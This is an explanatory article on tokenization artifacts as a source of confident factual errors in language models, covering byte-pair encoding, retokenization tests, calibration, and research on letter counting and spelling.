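# Tokenization artifacts as a source of confident factual errors in language models

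## What a tokenizer does and what counts as a confident error

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and gives the language model one number for each token. When the model writes, the tokenizer turns the model's numbers back into text. A tokenization artifact is a fault in the output caused by where the tokenizer cuts the text. People suspect such artifacts when a model miscounts letters, adds long numbers incorrectly or mixes up rare names, because the right answer depends on the characters inside the tokens. This is often hard to confirm, since a model may also miscount because it counts badly, or confuse a name because the name rarely appears in its training data.

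Two videos from 2026 show this kind of error. On 8 July OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a new model for ChatGPT's voice mode. A day later, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reported that a TikTok user known as Husk had asked it how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen". It answered two, but the correct count is four. In September Husk asked again and got three. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the voice mode spelled the word aloud correctly, immediately gave the count as three, and kept giving that count through repeated corrections. An OpenAI employee told Husk that the voice mode still ran on GPT-Live-1 and had not passed the question to a stronger model, which it can do.

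A viewer cannot tell from these clips whether the tokenizer caused the errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that in the original ChatGPT Voice, one model transcribed the speech, a language model answered the transcript, and a third model read the answer aloud. The word "seventeen" therefore reached the language model as ordinary text. In GPT-Live, audio streams directly into the voice model and speech streams out of it, according to Uberti and Malkani's *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026). Neither account specifies the units GPT-Live uses to represent a spoken word, and those units need not match a text model's tokens. Audio can also introduce errors. In *Gpt-realtime 1.5*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that another OpenAI voice model occasionally dropped a digit when speaking a run of repeated digits, although the transcript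 of the same turn was correct.

In the September clip, the letters were already spelled out when the voice mode gave its count, so a simple tokenizer explanation is less likely and at least part of the error was in the counting. A single clip of a single model is limited evidence, but it shows why a wrong letter count alone is poor evidence about tokens.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

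A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that it can read and write. Most developers build it with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994 that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. Translation systems of the time typically stored 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and had no entry for any others, which was a serious problem in languages like German that form new compounds freely. BPE lets a system represent a missing word as a sequence of smaller pieces.

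The procedure starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary and counts again. Sennrich and colleagues' sample code uses a toy corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The first four merges are as follows.

| Merge | Count of the pair | low (×5) | lower (×2) | newest (×6) | widest (×3) |
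|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| e + s → es | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
| es + t → est | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| l + o → lo | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| lo + w → low | 7 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |

The pair e + s occurs six times in "newest" and three times in "widest", nine in all. The pair s + t also occurs nine times, and the code breaks the tie in favour of the pair it meets first. At the outset w + e is close behind with eight, but six of those eight come from "newest", where the first merge has just locked the e into "es", so its count drops to two. (The original code also puts a mark at the end of each word, which adds one merge after "est". The table leaves it out.)

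To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the learned merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" never occurs in the toy corpus. It starts as l o w e s t, the first two merges produce l o w est, and the next two produce low est. No other merge applies, so "lowest" becomes two tokens, low + est, which happen to be the word's stem and suffix.

That is partly luck, because frequency alone determines which words stay split. Three more merges on the same corpus add "ne", "new" and finally "newest" to the vocabulary, because "newest" is the most frequent word in the corpus. The ending "-est" is then a separate token in "lowest" but part of a larger token in "newest".

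Modern tokenizers follow the same recipe on a much larger scale. According to *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they start from bytes, the units in which computers store text (one per letter in English), and never merge across a space. A tokenizer's merge rules are fixed, so it always splits the same text into the same tokens. But companies train their tokenizers on different text, so different tokenizers can split the same word differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares many of them on the word "antidisestablishmentarianism". The Fuyu model's tokenizer used four tokens, Grok's five, GPT-5's six and that of the early Llama models nine. The number of tokens a word splits into is its fragmentation, which rises as words get rarer. For 10,000 words picked at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, the paper reports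 averages of 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, or between two and three tokens per word. The most common words mostly need only one.

### From token to ID to embedding

Each vocabulary entry has a number, its token ID. After four merges, the toy vocabulary has ten letters and four merged units, for a total of 14 entries. Suppose the letters take IDs 0 to 9 and the merged units follow in order, so that "es" is 10, "est" is 11, "lo" is 12 and "low" is 13. The tokenizer then turns "lowest" into the sequence 13, 11, and the model receives only those two IDs for the word.

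The model uses each ID to look up an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token. The embeddings form a table with one row per vocabulary entry and *d* columns. The developers choose *d*, which was 620 in Sennrich and colleagues' translation systems. For "lowest", the model looks up rows 13 and 11 and starts its computation from them.

No letter is visible at either stage. The IDs are labels, and a tokenizer that assigned them in a different order would work just as well. The adjacent IDs of "lo" and "low", 12 and 13, carry no information about their shared letters. The rows of the embedding table usually start as random numbers, which training adjusts to help the model predict text. Nothing in the design makes the row for "low" resemble the rows for l, o and w, and no column of the table stores the number of letters. To count how many times w occurs in "lowest", a person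 can look at the word, but the model must have learned from other text that token 13 contains one w and token 11 contains none.

Models learn a good deal about spelling indirectly in this way, so they sometimes answer questions about letters correctly. Many tokenizers also pack several digits into one token, which causes the same problem with the digits of a long number. Byte-level models avoid the problem by reading text one byte at a time, but they have to process much longer sequences.

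### One string, many segmentations

A segmentation is one particular way of dividing a string into tokens from the vocabulary. The tokenizer always picks the same one, the canonical segmentation, and developers train most models on that one almost exclusively. Others exist. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the full set for a string *x* as

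T(*x*) = { *t* : decode(*t*) = *x* },

that is, every token sequence *t* that turns back into exactly *x* when the tokenizer joins its tokens together. Retokenization means feeding the model the same string in a different member of this set.

A string of *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps between them, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are at most 2^(*n*−1) segmentations. *PBoS* (2020), a paper on word embeddings, states the same count as a proposition. For "strawberry", which has ten letters, the limit is 2^9 = 512. The actual number is lower if any of the possible pieces are missing from the vocabulary. In the toy vocabulary, "lowest" has nine segmentations out of a possible 32. The first half can be low, lo + w or l + o + w, and the second half can be est, es + t or e + s + t. No other segmentation is possible because the vocabulary lacks entries such as "ow" and "we".

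In real vocabularies, the number of possible segmentations gets large quickly. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) shows that the short string "Hello, world" has hundreds. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that their abstract has more than 10^267 segmentations under Llama 2's vocabulary.

This surplus is useful for finding the cause of an error. Retokenization changes the model's input but not the text itself, so a change in the answer cannot come from the word's length, meaning or rarity in the language. But the alternative segmentations are themselves unfamiliar to the model, and a worse answer after retokenization may reflect only that unfamiliarity.

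### What "confident" means

Confidence has at least two meanings for a language model, and they can disagree about the same answer.

Token-probability confidence comes from the model's own arithmetic. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer with tokens *v*₁ to *v*ₖ is the product of the steps:

P(answer) = p(*v*₁) × p(*v*₂ | *v*₁) × … × p(*v*ₖ | *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ₋₁),

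where every factor also depends on the question. If the answer to a letter count is the single token "three" and the model gave that token 0.92, the confidence is 0.92. Longer answers need more care. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60, although the model was nearly sure at every step, so researchers often average over the tokens or look only at the one that carries the answer.

The product above is the probability of one token sequence, but other sequences can produce the same written answer. Geh and colleagues found that the canonical sequence usually holds nearly all of the probability, so ignoring the others does little harm. But for the word "tongueless", Google's Gemma model put about 47% of the word's probability on the canonical segmentation and about 52% on tongue + less. A confidence estimate based only on the canonical tokens would have missed more than half of the word's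 probability.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in words or as a percentage, such as "definitely", "I think" or "95% sure". The model generates these expressions as it does any other text, so they don't have to match its token probabilities. For example, it can write "definitely three" when it gives the token "three" a probability of 0.55.

We can judge the model's confidence in the "seventeen" clip only from its wording and tone. Tone is weak evidence because OpenAI lets developers set the tone and style of a GPT-Live-1 voice through its standing instructions. The model's repeated refusal to change its answer is better evidence of high stated confidence, but it doesn't give a numerical confidence level.

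Neither measure is worth much to a user unless it tracks the truth. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

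ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |,

where *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* the total.

Suppose a model answers 20 letter-counting questions. It states 90% confidence on ten of them and gets six of those right, a gap of 30 points. On the other ten it states 60% confidence and gets five right, a gap of 10 points. Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE, the average gap weighted by group size, is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20, or 20 points.

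A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in this example got 11 of 20 answers right, or 55%, so its ECE would have been zero if it had stated 55% confidence on every question. ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. With only 20 answers, one more or one fewer correct answer in a group changes that group's gap by 10 percentage points.

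A confident error is a wrong answer with high confidence on a measure that the evaluator has named. The evaluator also chooses the threshold for "high". At a threshold of 90%, the toy example contains four confident errors, all in the first group, and the five wrong answers at 60% do not count.

### Three kinds of factual error

Users call several different failures "factual errors". The first is a false claim about a string, such as the claim that "seventeen" contains three e's. The question contains everything needed to check the claim, and a line of code can do it. Zheng and colleagues' letter-counting test set consists of such questions, including the well-known one about the r's in "strawberry".

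A wrong calculation can also be checked without any knowledge of the world. One of Zheng and colleagues' test items is the sum 8492079913 + 4877278482, which equals 13369358395. The model can get this wrong because of how the tokenizer grouped the digits, or because it read every digit correctly but dropped a carry. The wrong total looks much the same in both cases.

The hardest errors to trace are false claims about the world that result from misreading a name or number. For example, a user asks about a drug with a rare name, and the model describes a different drug with a nearly identical spelling. The description may be accurate for that other drug. Checking it requires an outside source, and even confirming the mistake doesn't establish its cause, because the model may have processed the name correctly but lack information about the drug. Most wrong answers to trivia questions probably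 come from this kind of missing knowledge, not from tokenization.

One reply can contain more than one of these failures. If a model adds two invoices incorrectly and then tells a customer the total due, the customer sees a false statement about a debt, but the error began in the addition. For diagnosis, it is most useful to label the reply by the first step that went wrong.

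## How to test whether tokenization caused an error

Tokenization caused an error if the model would have answered correctly had the tokenizer cut the text differently. Nobody can observe this directly, because a model trains with one tokenizer. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, write the effect of a vocabulary entry as a difference,

ψ = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀,

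where *Y*₁ is how well the model predicts a word that has its own token, and *Y*₀ is how well it would have predicted the same word if the vocabulary had lacked that token. Any real model supplies only one of these numbers. An evaluator has to estimate the other from a comparison, and the comparison is only as good as its match on everything else, including the word's length and rarity.

The four main kinds of test, roughly from weakest to strongest, are inspecting how the tokenizer split the text, checking whether errors are more common on heavily split text, giving the model the same text split into different tokens, and comparing models trained alike except for the tokenizer.

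### Inspecting the segmentation

Developers of open models publish their tokenizers, so anyone can see how a string splits into tokens. *Debugging code world models* (2026), which studies models that predict the results of running programs, gives an example. A program had to split the string `a-.-.b` at each `-.` separator. On its own, `-.` is a single token (number 14863), but the tokenizer splits the full string into `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, which doesn't include that token. The model got the program's output wrong.

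The paper's explanation, that the model couldn't find the separator among the tokens, fits the facts. But the model might have failed anyway, for instance because it handles repeated separators badly, so inspecting the tokens can only show that tokenization could have caused the error.

It is more useful for ruling tokenization out, such as when a model miscounts letters it has already written out as separate tokens.

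Checking the tokens of the answer can also help. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and told open models to replace them. In some of the more than 11,000 trials, the model wrote the old word again in different tokens. For example, "unbelievable" was one token in the input and un + bel + ievable in the output. The researchers argue that the model treated the new tokens as a new word. But a model that simply failed to replace the word might also split it unusually when copying it. When the researchers blocked the tokens that led to these copies, the models often made a proper replacement. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, since a model that can't write the old word has to write something else.

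### Correlating errors with segmentation

If tokenization causes errors, models should make more of them on text with many split words. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, tested this on seven tasks and four models. They gave each input text a "tokenization penalty", which they calculated in several ways. The most successful version uses the probability *p*ᵢ that the model assigned to each of a split word's *k* tokens:

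penalty = weight × (1/*k*) × Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ).

The weight is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words. A common noun that splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 has a penalty of 2 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.67. A single-token word has no penalty.

The researchers then checked whether the texts a model got wrong had higher penalties on average than those it got right. When they scored each text by its worst word, the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 17 of the 28 combinations of task and model, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

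This is evidence of an association, but other causes could explain much of it. The total number of tokens in the input, which mostly reflects text length, was also significant in 12 of the 28 combinations. On grade-school maths problems, that count predicted errors for all four models, presumably because longer problems are harder, while the worst-word penalty predicted them for none. The penalty is also high for any split word to which the model assigns a low probability, so it partly measures rarity. In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the texts that Llama got wrong contained fewer split words than those it got right.

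Pawar and colleagues also give an example in which the Phi model's answer about ostriches went from wrong to right after they replaced "bury" (two tokens) with "hide" (one token). But "hide" also has a slightly different meaning, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. They call tokenization a weak cause of errors and claim only a correlation. Spelling tests such as CharBench need the same caution, because longer words tend to have both more tokens and more letters to count.

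Lesci and colleagues controlled for rarity with what economists call a regression discontinuity design. BPE stops adding entries to the vocabulary at a size the developers chose in advance, such as 32,000. The last candidates added and the first ones left out are about equally common. If a model predicts those added much better than those left out, with a sudden jump at the cutoff, the vocabulary is the likely reason.

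The researchers trained their own models because they needed to know which entries would have come next. In a model with 57 million parameters, having a token raised a string's average log-probability from −10.60 to −7.72. This gap of 2.88 made the string about 17 times more probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1, or 2.7 times the probability. Apart from a sharp drop early on, the gap did not shrink with more training.

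So the tokenizer can change the probability a model assigns to a string, even when frequency is nearly the same. But these were small models trained mostly on English, and the method gives an average over many strings. It doesn't show whether a model would answer a question about any one of them correctly.

### Giving the model the same text in different tokens

Retokenization avoids the need for matching because the word stays the same. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) on 20 English benchmarks. They replaced the default segmentation with a random finer one in one condition and gave every character its own token in another. Ghosh and Jyothi ran similar tests on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows how much of its default score each model lost on average.

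| Model | Tests | Loss with random segmentation | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20 benchmarks, English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 benchmarks, English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20 benchmarks, English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 tasks, 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 tasks, 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6 tasks, 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |

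The English losses are surprisingly small for input so rare in the models' training data. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. A model's early layers combine the characters of a word into something close to the model's usual representation of the whole word. When the researchers blocked the connections between those characters, performance fell substantially.

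Llama-3.1-8B lost about twice as much accuracy in the multilingual tests as in the English ones, although the tasks also differed. Finer segmentations make the input longer, which could itself reduce accuracy, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test with segmentations at most 5% longer than the default. Accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) but fell from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, so input length does not fully explain the losses.

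In some languages the test is hardly possible. Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Armenian so finely that many sentences have only one valid segmentation.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tracked when this robustness appears during OLMo-2-7B's training. They showed the model a passage in unusual tokens, followed by the same passage in default tokens, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Without the first copy, the model's average loss was about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8% for the correct token. With the first copy, the loss fell to 0.06 nats, a typical probability of 94%. The model could therefore use the first copy to predict the second despite the different tokens, and it got better at this during pretraining.

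Models recognise retokenized text more easily than they work from it. OLMo-2's results with retokenized prompts on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, improved most when developers began training it on example requests and answers. Zheng and colleagues found the same for ordinary requests. Before that stage, when input was split into single characters, models often replied with garbled text, and fewer than a third of the words in their replies were common English words. An evaluator should therefore test the version of the model that made the error.

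Even the finished model is somewhat sensitive to how a prompt is tokenized. Jain and colleagues compared the model's internal state after default and retokenized prompts. As pretraining went on, the average difference shrank in the earlier layers they examined but grew in the last one. The model also continued to do worse on HumanEval problems when the prompts were retokenized.

### Why a gain counts for more than a loss

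If a model answers worse on retokenized text, the unfamiliar segmentation may be the cause. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B pairs of words, one misspelled and one spelled correctly but split into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, though it could repeat words in unusual tokens with 92% accuracy. The model apparently processes retokenized text as if it were full of typos.

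Real typos may even do less harm than unusual tokenization. Jain and colleagues found that OLMo-2 wrote working programs more often from prompts with typos than from correctly spelled prompts split into unusual tokens. But they put typos only in the plain-language part of each problem, so the comparison is rough.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, provide the best estimate of how much unfamiliarity matters. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model questions about the letters in words, each after ten solved examples. When all the examples used default tokens, the model scored 83.8% on questions in default tokens and 72.3% on retokenized ones, a gap of 11.5 points. When the researchers retokenized the examples as well, the scores rose to 86.4% and 80.7%, which halved the gap to 5.7 points without any change to the model.

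Further training on varied segmentations helps more. A smaller Llama model that had seen only default tokens lost 29.8% of its accuracy under random segmentations. After this training, its accuracy stayed nearly constant however finely the researchers split the text, and it did no worse on default input.

A drop in performance under retokenization is therefore weak evidence about ordinary inputs, but a gain is much stronger evidence. The alternative segmentation starts at a disadvantage, so if the model still does better with it, the default segmentation was probably hurting performance.

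Zheng and colleagues found such gains for Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks they designed for the purpose. The last row of the table gives results from their main experiment on CUTE, an existing benchmark that tests how well models handle tasks involving the characters inside their tokens.

| Task | Alternative segmentation | Default accuracy | Alternative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
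| Finding words whose initials spell a given string | single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | digits in threes from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |
| CUTE | single characters | 68.0% | 52.7% |

The arithmetic result is the most convincing. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913. Both versions have four tokens of a common kind, so the right-grouped version is only slightly unusual input for the model. (Typing commas into the number has a similar effect, but it also changes the text.) Grouping from the right reduced the share of wrong answers from 63.5% to 29.8%, which suggests that the default grouping caused at least half of the errors.

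For letter counting, the share of wrong answers fell only from 33.5% to 26.5% when the model could see every letter, so about a fifth of the errors disappeared. Tokenization may have caused more of the original errors than that, since the unfamiliar input could have caused some new ones. But many of the remaining errors probably come from poor counting.

Given the drop on CUTE, the results in the other four rows may not generalise. Single characters evidently don't help with every question about letters, and the researchers picked those four tasks because they expected a benefit.

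Evaluators should be especially careful with a gain on a single question, because anyone who tries hundreds of segmentations will find a few that work. Jain and colleagues tried 256 random segmentations for each of five HumanEval problems, and between 1 and 13 of them led to a working program. On HumanEval as a whole, repeated sampling from the default prompt solved more problems than retokenization did. Evaluators should therefore choose the alternative segmentation in advance and compare it with repeated runs of the default. An answer that changes under retokenization may signal a problem, but the change alone doesn't identify the cause.

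### Training models that differ only in their tokenizer

Retokenization tests a finished model, which has already adapted to its default tokens. To learn how a tokenizer affects a model throughout training, researchers have to train several models with different tokenizers. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each. All had the same design, number of training steps and mix of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish text. Any token that appeared in more than one vocabulary started with the same embedding in each model that used it. Vocabulary sizes ranged from 259 entries for ByT5's tokenizer, which reads single bytes, to about 250,000.

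The test began with easy questions, such as the capital of France, which most of the models answered correctly. The researchers then changed the wording or spelling as real users might, for example with typos, missing accents or decorative Unicode letters, and measured the relative drop in accuracy. The drop averaged 24%, ranging from 17% for TokenMonster, an unconventional tokenizer with a small English vocabulary, to 27% for Mistral's Tekken tokenizer.

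Reading bytes helped ByT5 more with some kinds of errors than with others. The model lost 4% on English spelling and grammar mistakes, compared with an average of 11%. On English text with noise such as typos and scanning errors, it lost 14%, compared with an average of 15%.

The cause is especially clear for decorative Unicode letters, which reduced accuracy by 53% on average but by only 11% for the model with XGLM's tokenizer. That tokenizer converts decorative letters to plain ones before it splits the text, which also means the model cannot reproduce the decorative ones.

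The researchers also tested whether the amount of training text or model size explained the differences in robustness. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those with longer tokens saw more text. Models saw about 471 gigabytes with Gemma-2's tokenizer, compared with 100 with ByT5's. The researchers then trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences. Model size also mattered little. With Llama-3.2's tokenizer, the average drop was 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 22% at 7 billion.

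*TokSuite* is good evidence that the choice of tokenizer affects how well small models handle messy text. It's harder to tell which feature of a tokenizer is responsible, because the 14 tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm and treatment of special characters. The main comparison also has only one model per tokenizer, so some of the smaller differences could be due to random variation in training. The models were not instruction-tuned and answered only multiple-choice questions.

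Retraining is less useful than retokenization for investigating a single wrong answer. As Lesci and colleagues point out, retraining estimates the average effect for a family of models, but the evaluator wants to know about the particular model that made the mistake.

### Testing one wrong answer

Suppose a model claims that "unbelievable" contains two e's, when it contains three. The following procedure needs a model that accepts token IDs directly, as open-weight models do. Most hosted chat services accept only text. Their users can put spaces between the letters, but that changes the text as well as the tokens.

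1. Ask the same question 20 times at the model's usual settings. Suppose it answers wrongly 16 times. If it had been wrong only once or twice, the original error would have been mostly chance.
2. Look at the segmentation. Here the word is one token, so the letters are hidden and the test can continue. If each letter already had its own token, hidden letters could not be the cause.
3. Choose one alternative, such as twelve single letters, and ask another 20 times. Retokenize only the word. Leave the rest of the prompt alone, including the special markers around the user's message. Zheng and colleagues found that a small model trained without such markers produced mostly gibberish from retokenized input.
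4. Ask the model to repeat and define the word in its new tokens, to make sure that it still recognises it.
5. Test counting separately. Give the model a list of twelve short, common words in which "cat" appears three times, and ask how often it appears. Each word should be a single token.

If the model is right 17 times out of 20 with single letters but only 4 times out of 20 with the default segmentation, the default segmentation very likely contributed to the error. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests. If the model no longer recognises the word in step 4, the result is uninformative, because that alone could explain any failure.

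An unchanged error rate would rule out the default segmentation as the cause. In that case, the model recognises the word and each letter has its own token, but it still answers wrongly about 16 times out of 20. If it also miscounts the cats, the likely cause is poor counting. Tokenization could still have contributed indirectly, because a model that rarely saw separate letters in training may never have learned to count them well. Only training a comparable model with a different tokenizer could test that.

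## Diagnosing spelling and letter-counting errors

To count the r's in "strawberry", a model needs the letters of the word and a way to count them. Many models can spell most of their tokens when asked, so the simplest explanation for a wrong count, that tokenization hides the letters, may not be the right one. An evaluator has to find out which letters the model can recover and how it then counts them.

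### How models learn to spell

Training text contains indirect evidence about the letters inside tokens, partly because the same word can be split into tokens in different ways. *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of "strawberry", which the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o turns into a single token, number 101830, when a space comes before it. A commenter adds that the word takes three tokens without the space and four in capitals. A model that learns to treat all of these as the same word also learns how token 101830 relates to shorter tokens. In *StochasTok*, a study of models pretrained on deliberately varied segmentations, the variation helped the models learn details of spelling, which supports this explanation.

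Text that spells words out is a more direct source. But Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues point out in *The Strawberry Problem* (2025) that people seldom write such text, because readers can see the letters for themselves. A rare token may hardly ever appear next to its own spelling. The LessWrong essay gives the example of "riedenheit", a single GPT-4o token that comes from the German word "Zufriedenheit" (contentment). When a user asked ChatGPT to spell it, ChatGPT spelled "Zufriedenheit" instead. A second attempt without quotation marks succeeded, but the tokenizer had split that string into three tokens that were more common. The wording of the prompt also matters, since ChatGPT spelled the single token correctly when the essay's author rephrased the question.

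The tokenizer's merge rules also create patterns that, over billions of tokens, carry information about which letters a token contains. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, for example, the tokenizer always joins "lo" and "w" into "low", so a model never sees the token "lo" followed by the token "w".

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, measured these clues separately. They trained a small model, nanoGPT, on about 13 billion tokens of web text, then trained a classifier to tell from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter. Half of the test tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers also matched the lengths of the tokens with and without the letter, because a long token is more likely to contain any given letter.

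To see where the knowledge came from, they trained further models on altered text, with either BPE tokens or whole words as the vocabulary.

| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each vocabulary entry replaced by its own fixed random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The last row isolates the tokenizer's effect. Random letters have no spelling rules or meanings to learn, yet the classifier scored 8 points above chance with BPE. In a follow-up with merge rules the researchers wrote, it scored 62.4%. The score dropped to 50.1% when they swapped the tokens at random, which erased the traces of the merges.

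English spelling contributes even more. Sato and Sasano trained another model on ordinary text cut into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became ent + erp + ris + e. For blocks that begin a word, the classifier did no better than chance (50.1%). For later blocks it scored 80.3%, because English restricts which letters can follow earlier ones. Removing word endings such as "-ed" and "-ly" from the training text of the whole-word models lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points.

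These are small models, and larger ones do better. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scored 84.0% on the same test. nanoGPT's score fell with token length, from 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters to 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

### Why the ability arrives late

Cosma and colleagues studied when a model becomes able to use what it has learned about letters. They trained small models from scratch on 19 synthetic tasks. Seven involved moving, replacing or removing whole words, and the other twelve involved letters, such as deleting every r from a sentence or writing it backwards. None involved counting. The "words" were random strings of four, six or eight characters, each with its own token, so meaning and grammar could not help.

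Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed low for much of training and then rose suddenly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens. The table shows the training step at which the rise began for three model sizes, with four-character tokens.

| Model size | 8,192 vocabulary entries | 16,384 vocabulary entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | not within 750,000 steps | not within 750,000 steps |
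| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 |

The researchers explain the jump with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links suddenly join into one large network. Here the links connect tokens to their letters, and the model begins to generalise once it has learned enough of them. The theory predicts that the delay grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should lengthen the delay by about 41%. The table shows increases of 44% for the middle model and 36% for the largest, both close to the prediction. On Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, the 10-million-parameter model learned the letter tasks only when the researchers gave it direct access to the characters.

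The scoring may partly explain the suddenness. Cosma and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every character was right, and each sentence had 16 words, so steady progress would not show up in the scores for a long time. Sato and Sasano's experiment tested one letter at a time, and accuracy was already 61.4% at nanoGPT's first checkpoint and rose to 66.7% by the end. Models probably learn letters gradually and can do tasks that require all of them at once only late in training.

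### How well models spell when asked

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested four models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. They showed each model three examples, such as "hello" followed by its letters separated by spaces, and then had it spell a single token of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, but Amber-6.7B only 58.9%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later position but was still above 70% at the fifth letter.

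Amber has the smallest vocabulary of the four, with 32,000 entries compared with LLaMA3's 128,256. From Cosma and colleagues' results alone, we would expect it to spell better, so other differences, such as the training data, must have mattered more. The scores are not strictly comparable, because each model spelled tokens from its own vocabulary.

Hiraoka and Inui also tested whether the models' internal representations contain a token's letters. Using the embedding alone, a classifier could predict the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the four models, but it did progressively worse on later letters. Using the upper layers, it could predict almost every letter. The researchers conclude that the embedding stores only part of the spelling and that later layers reconstruct the rest. The comparison somewhat favours the later layers, because they also have information about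 the letters the model has already written, which can make the next letter easy to guess, as with the final e after "l a n g u a g".

Spelling a word out first makes it easier for a model to answer questions about the word's letters. The model recovers one letter at a time, with a full pass through its layers for each, and can use the letters it has already written. If it has to reply with a single number, it must recover and count the letters before it writes anything.

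### What CharBench found

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, tested models under that stricter condition. Their prompt told the model to answer with the final number and nothing else, so it couldn't spell the word first. They sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection, balanced by length, and used them in four tasks:

- Count a letter, such as the s's in "mississippi" (4).
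- Count the different letters in a word, such as "balloon" (5).
- Find the first position of a letter, such as e in "cheese", counting from zero (2).
- Find the last position of a letter, such as n in "cinnamon", counting from zero (7).

The seven models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Count a letter | Count different letters | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
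| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Average | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

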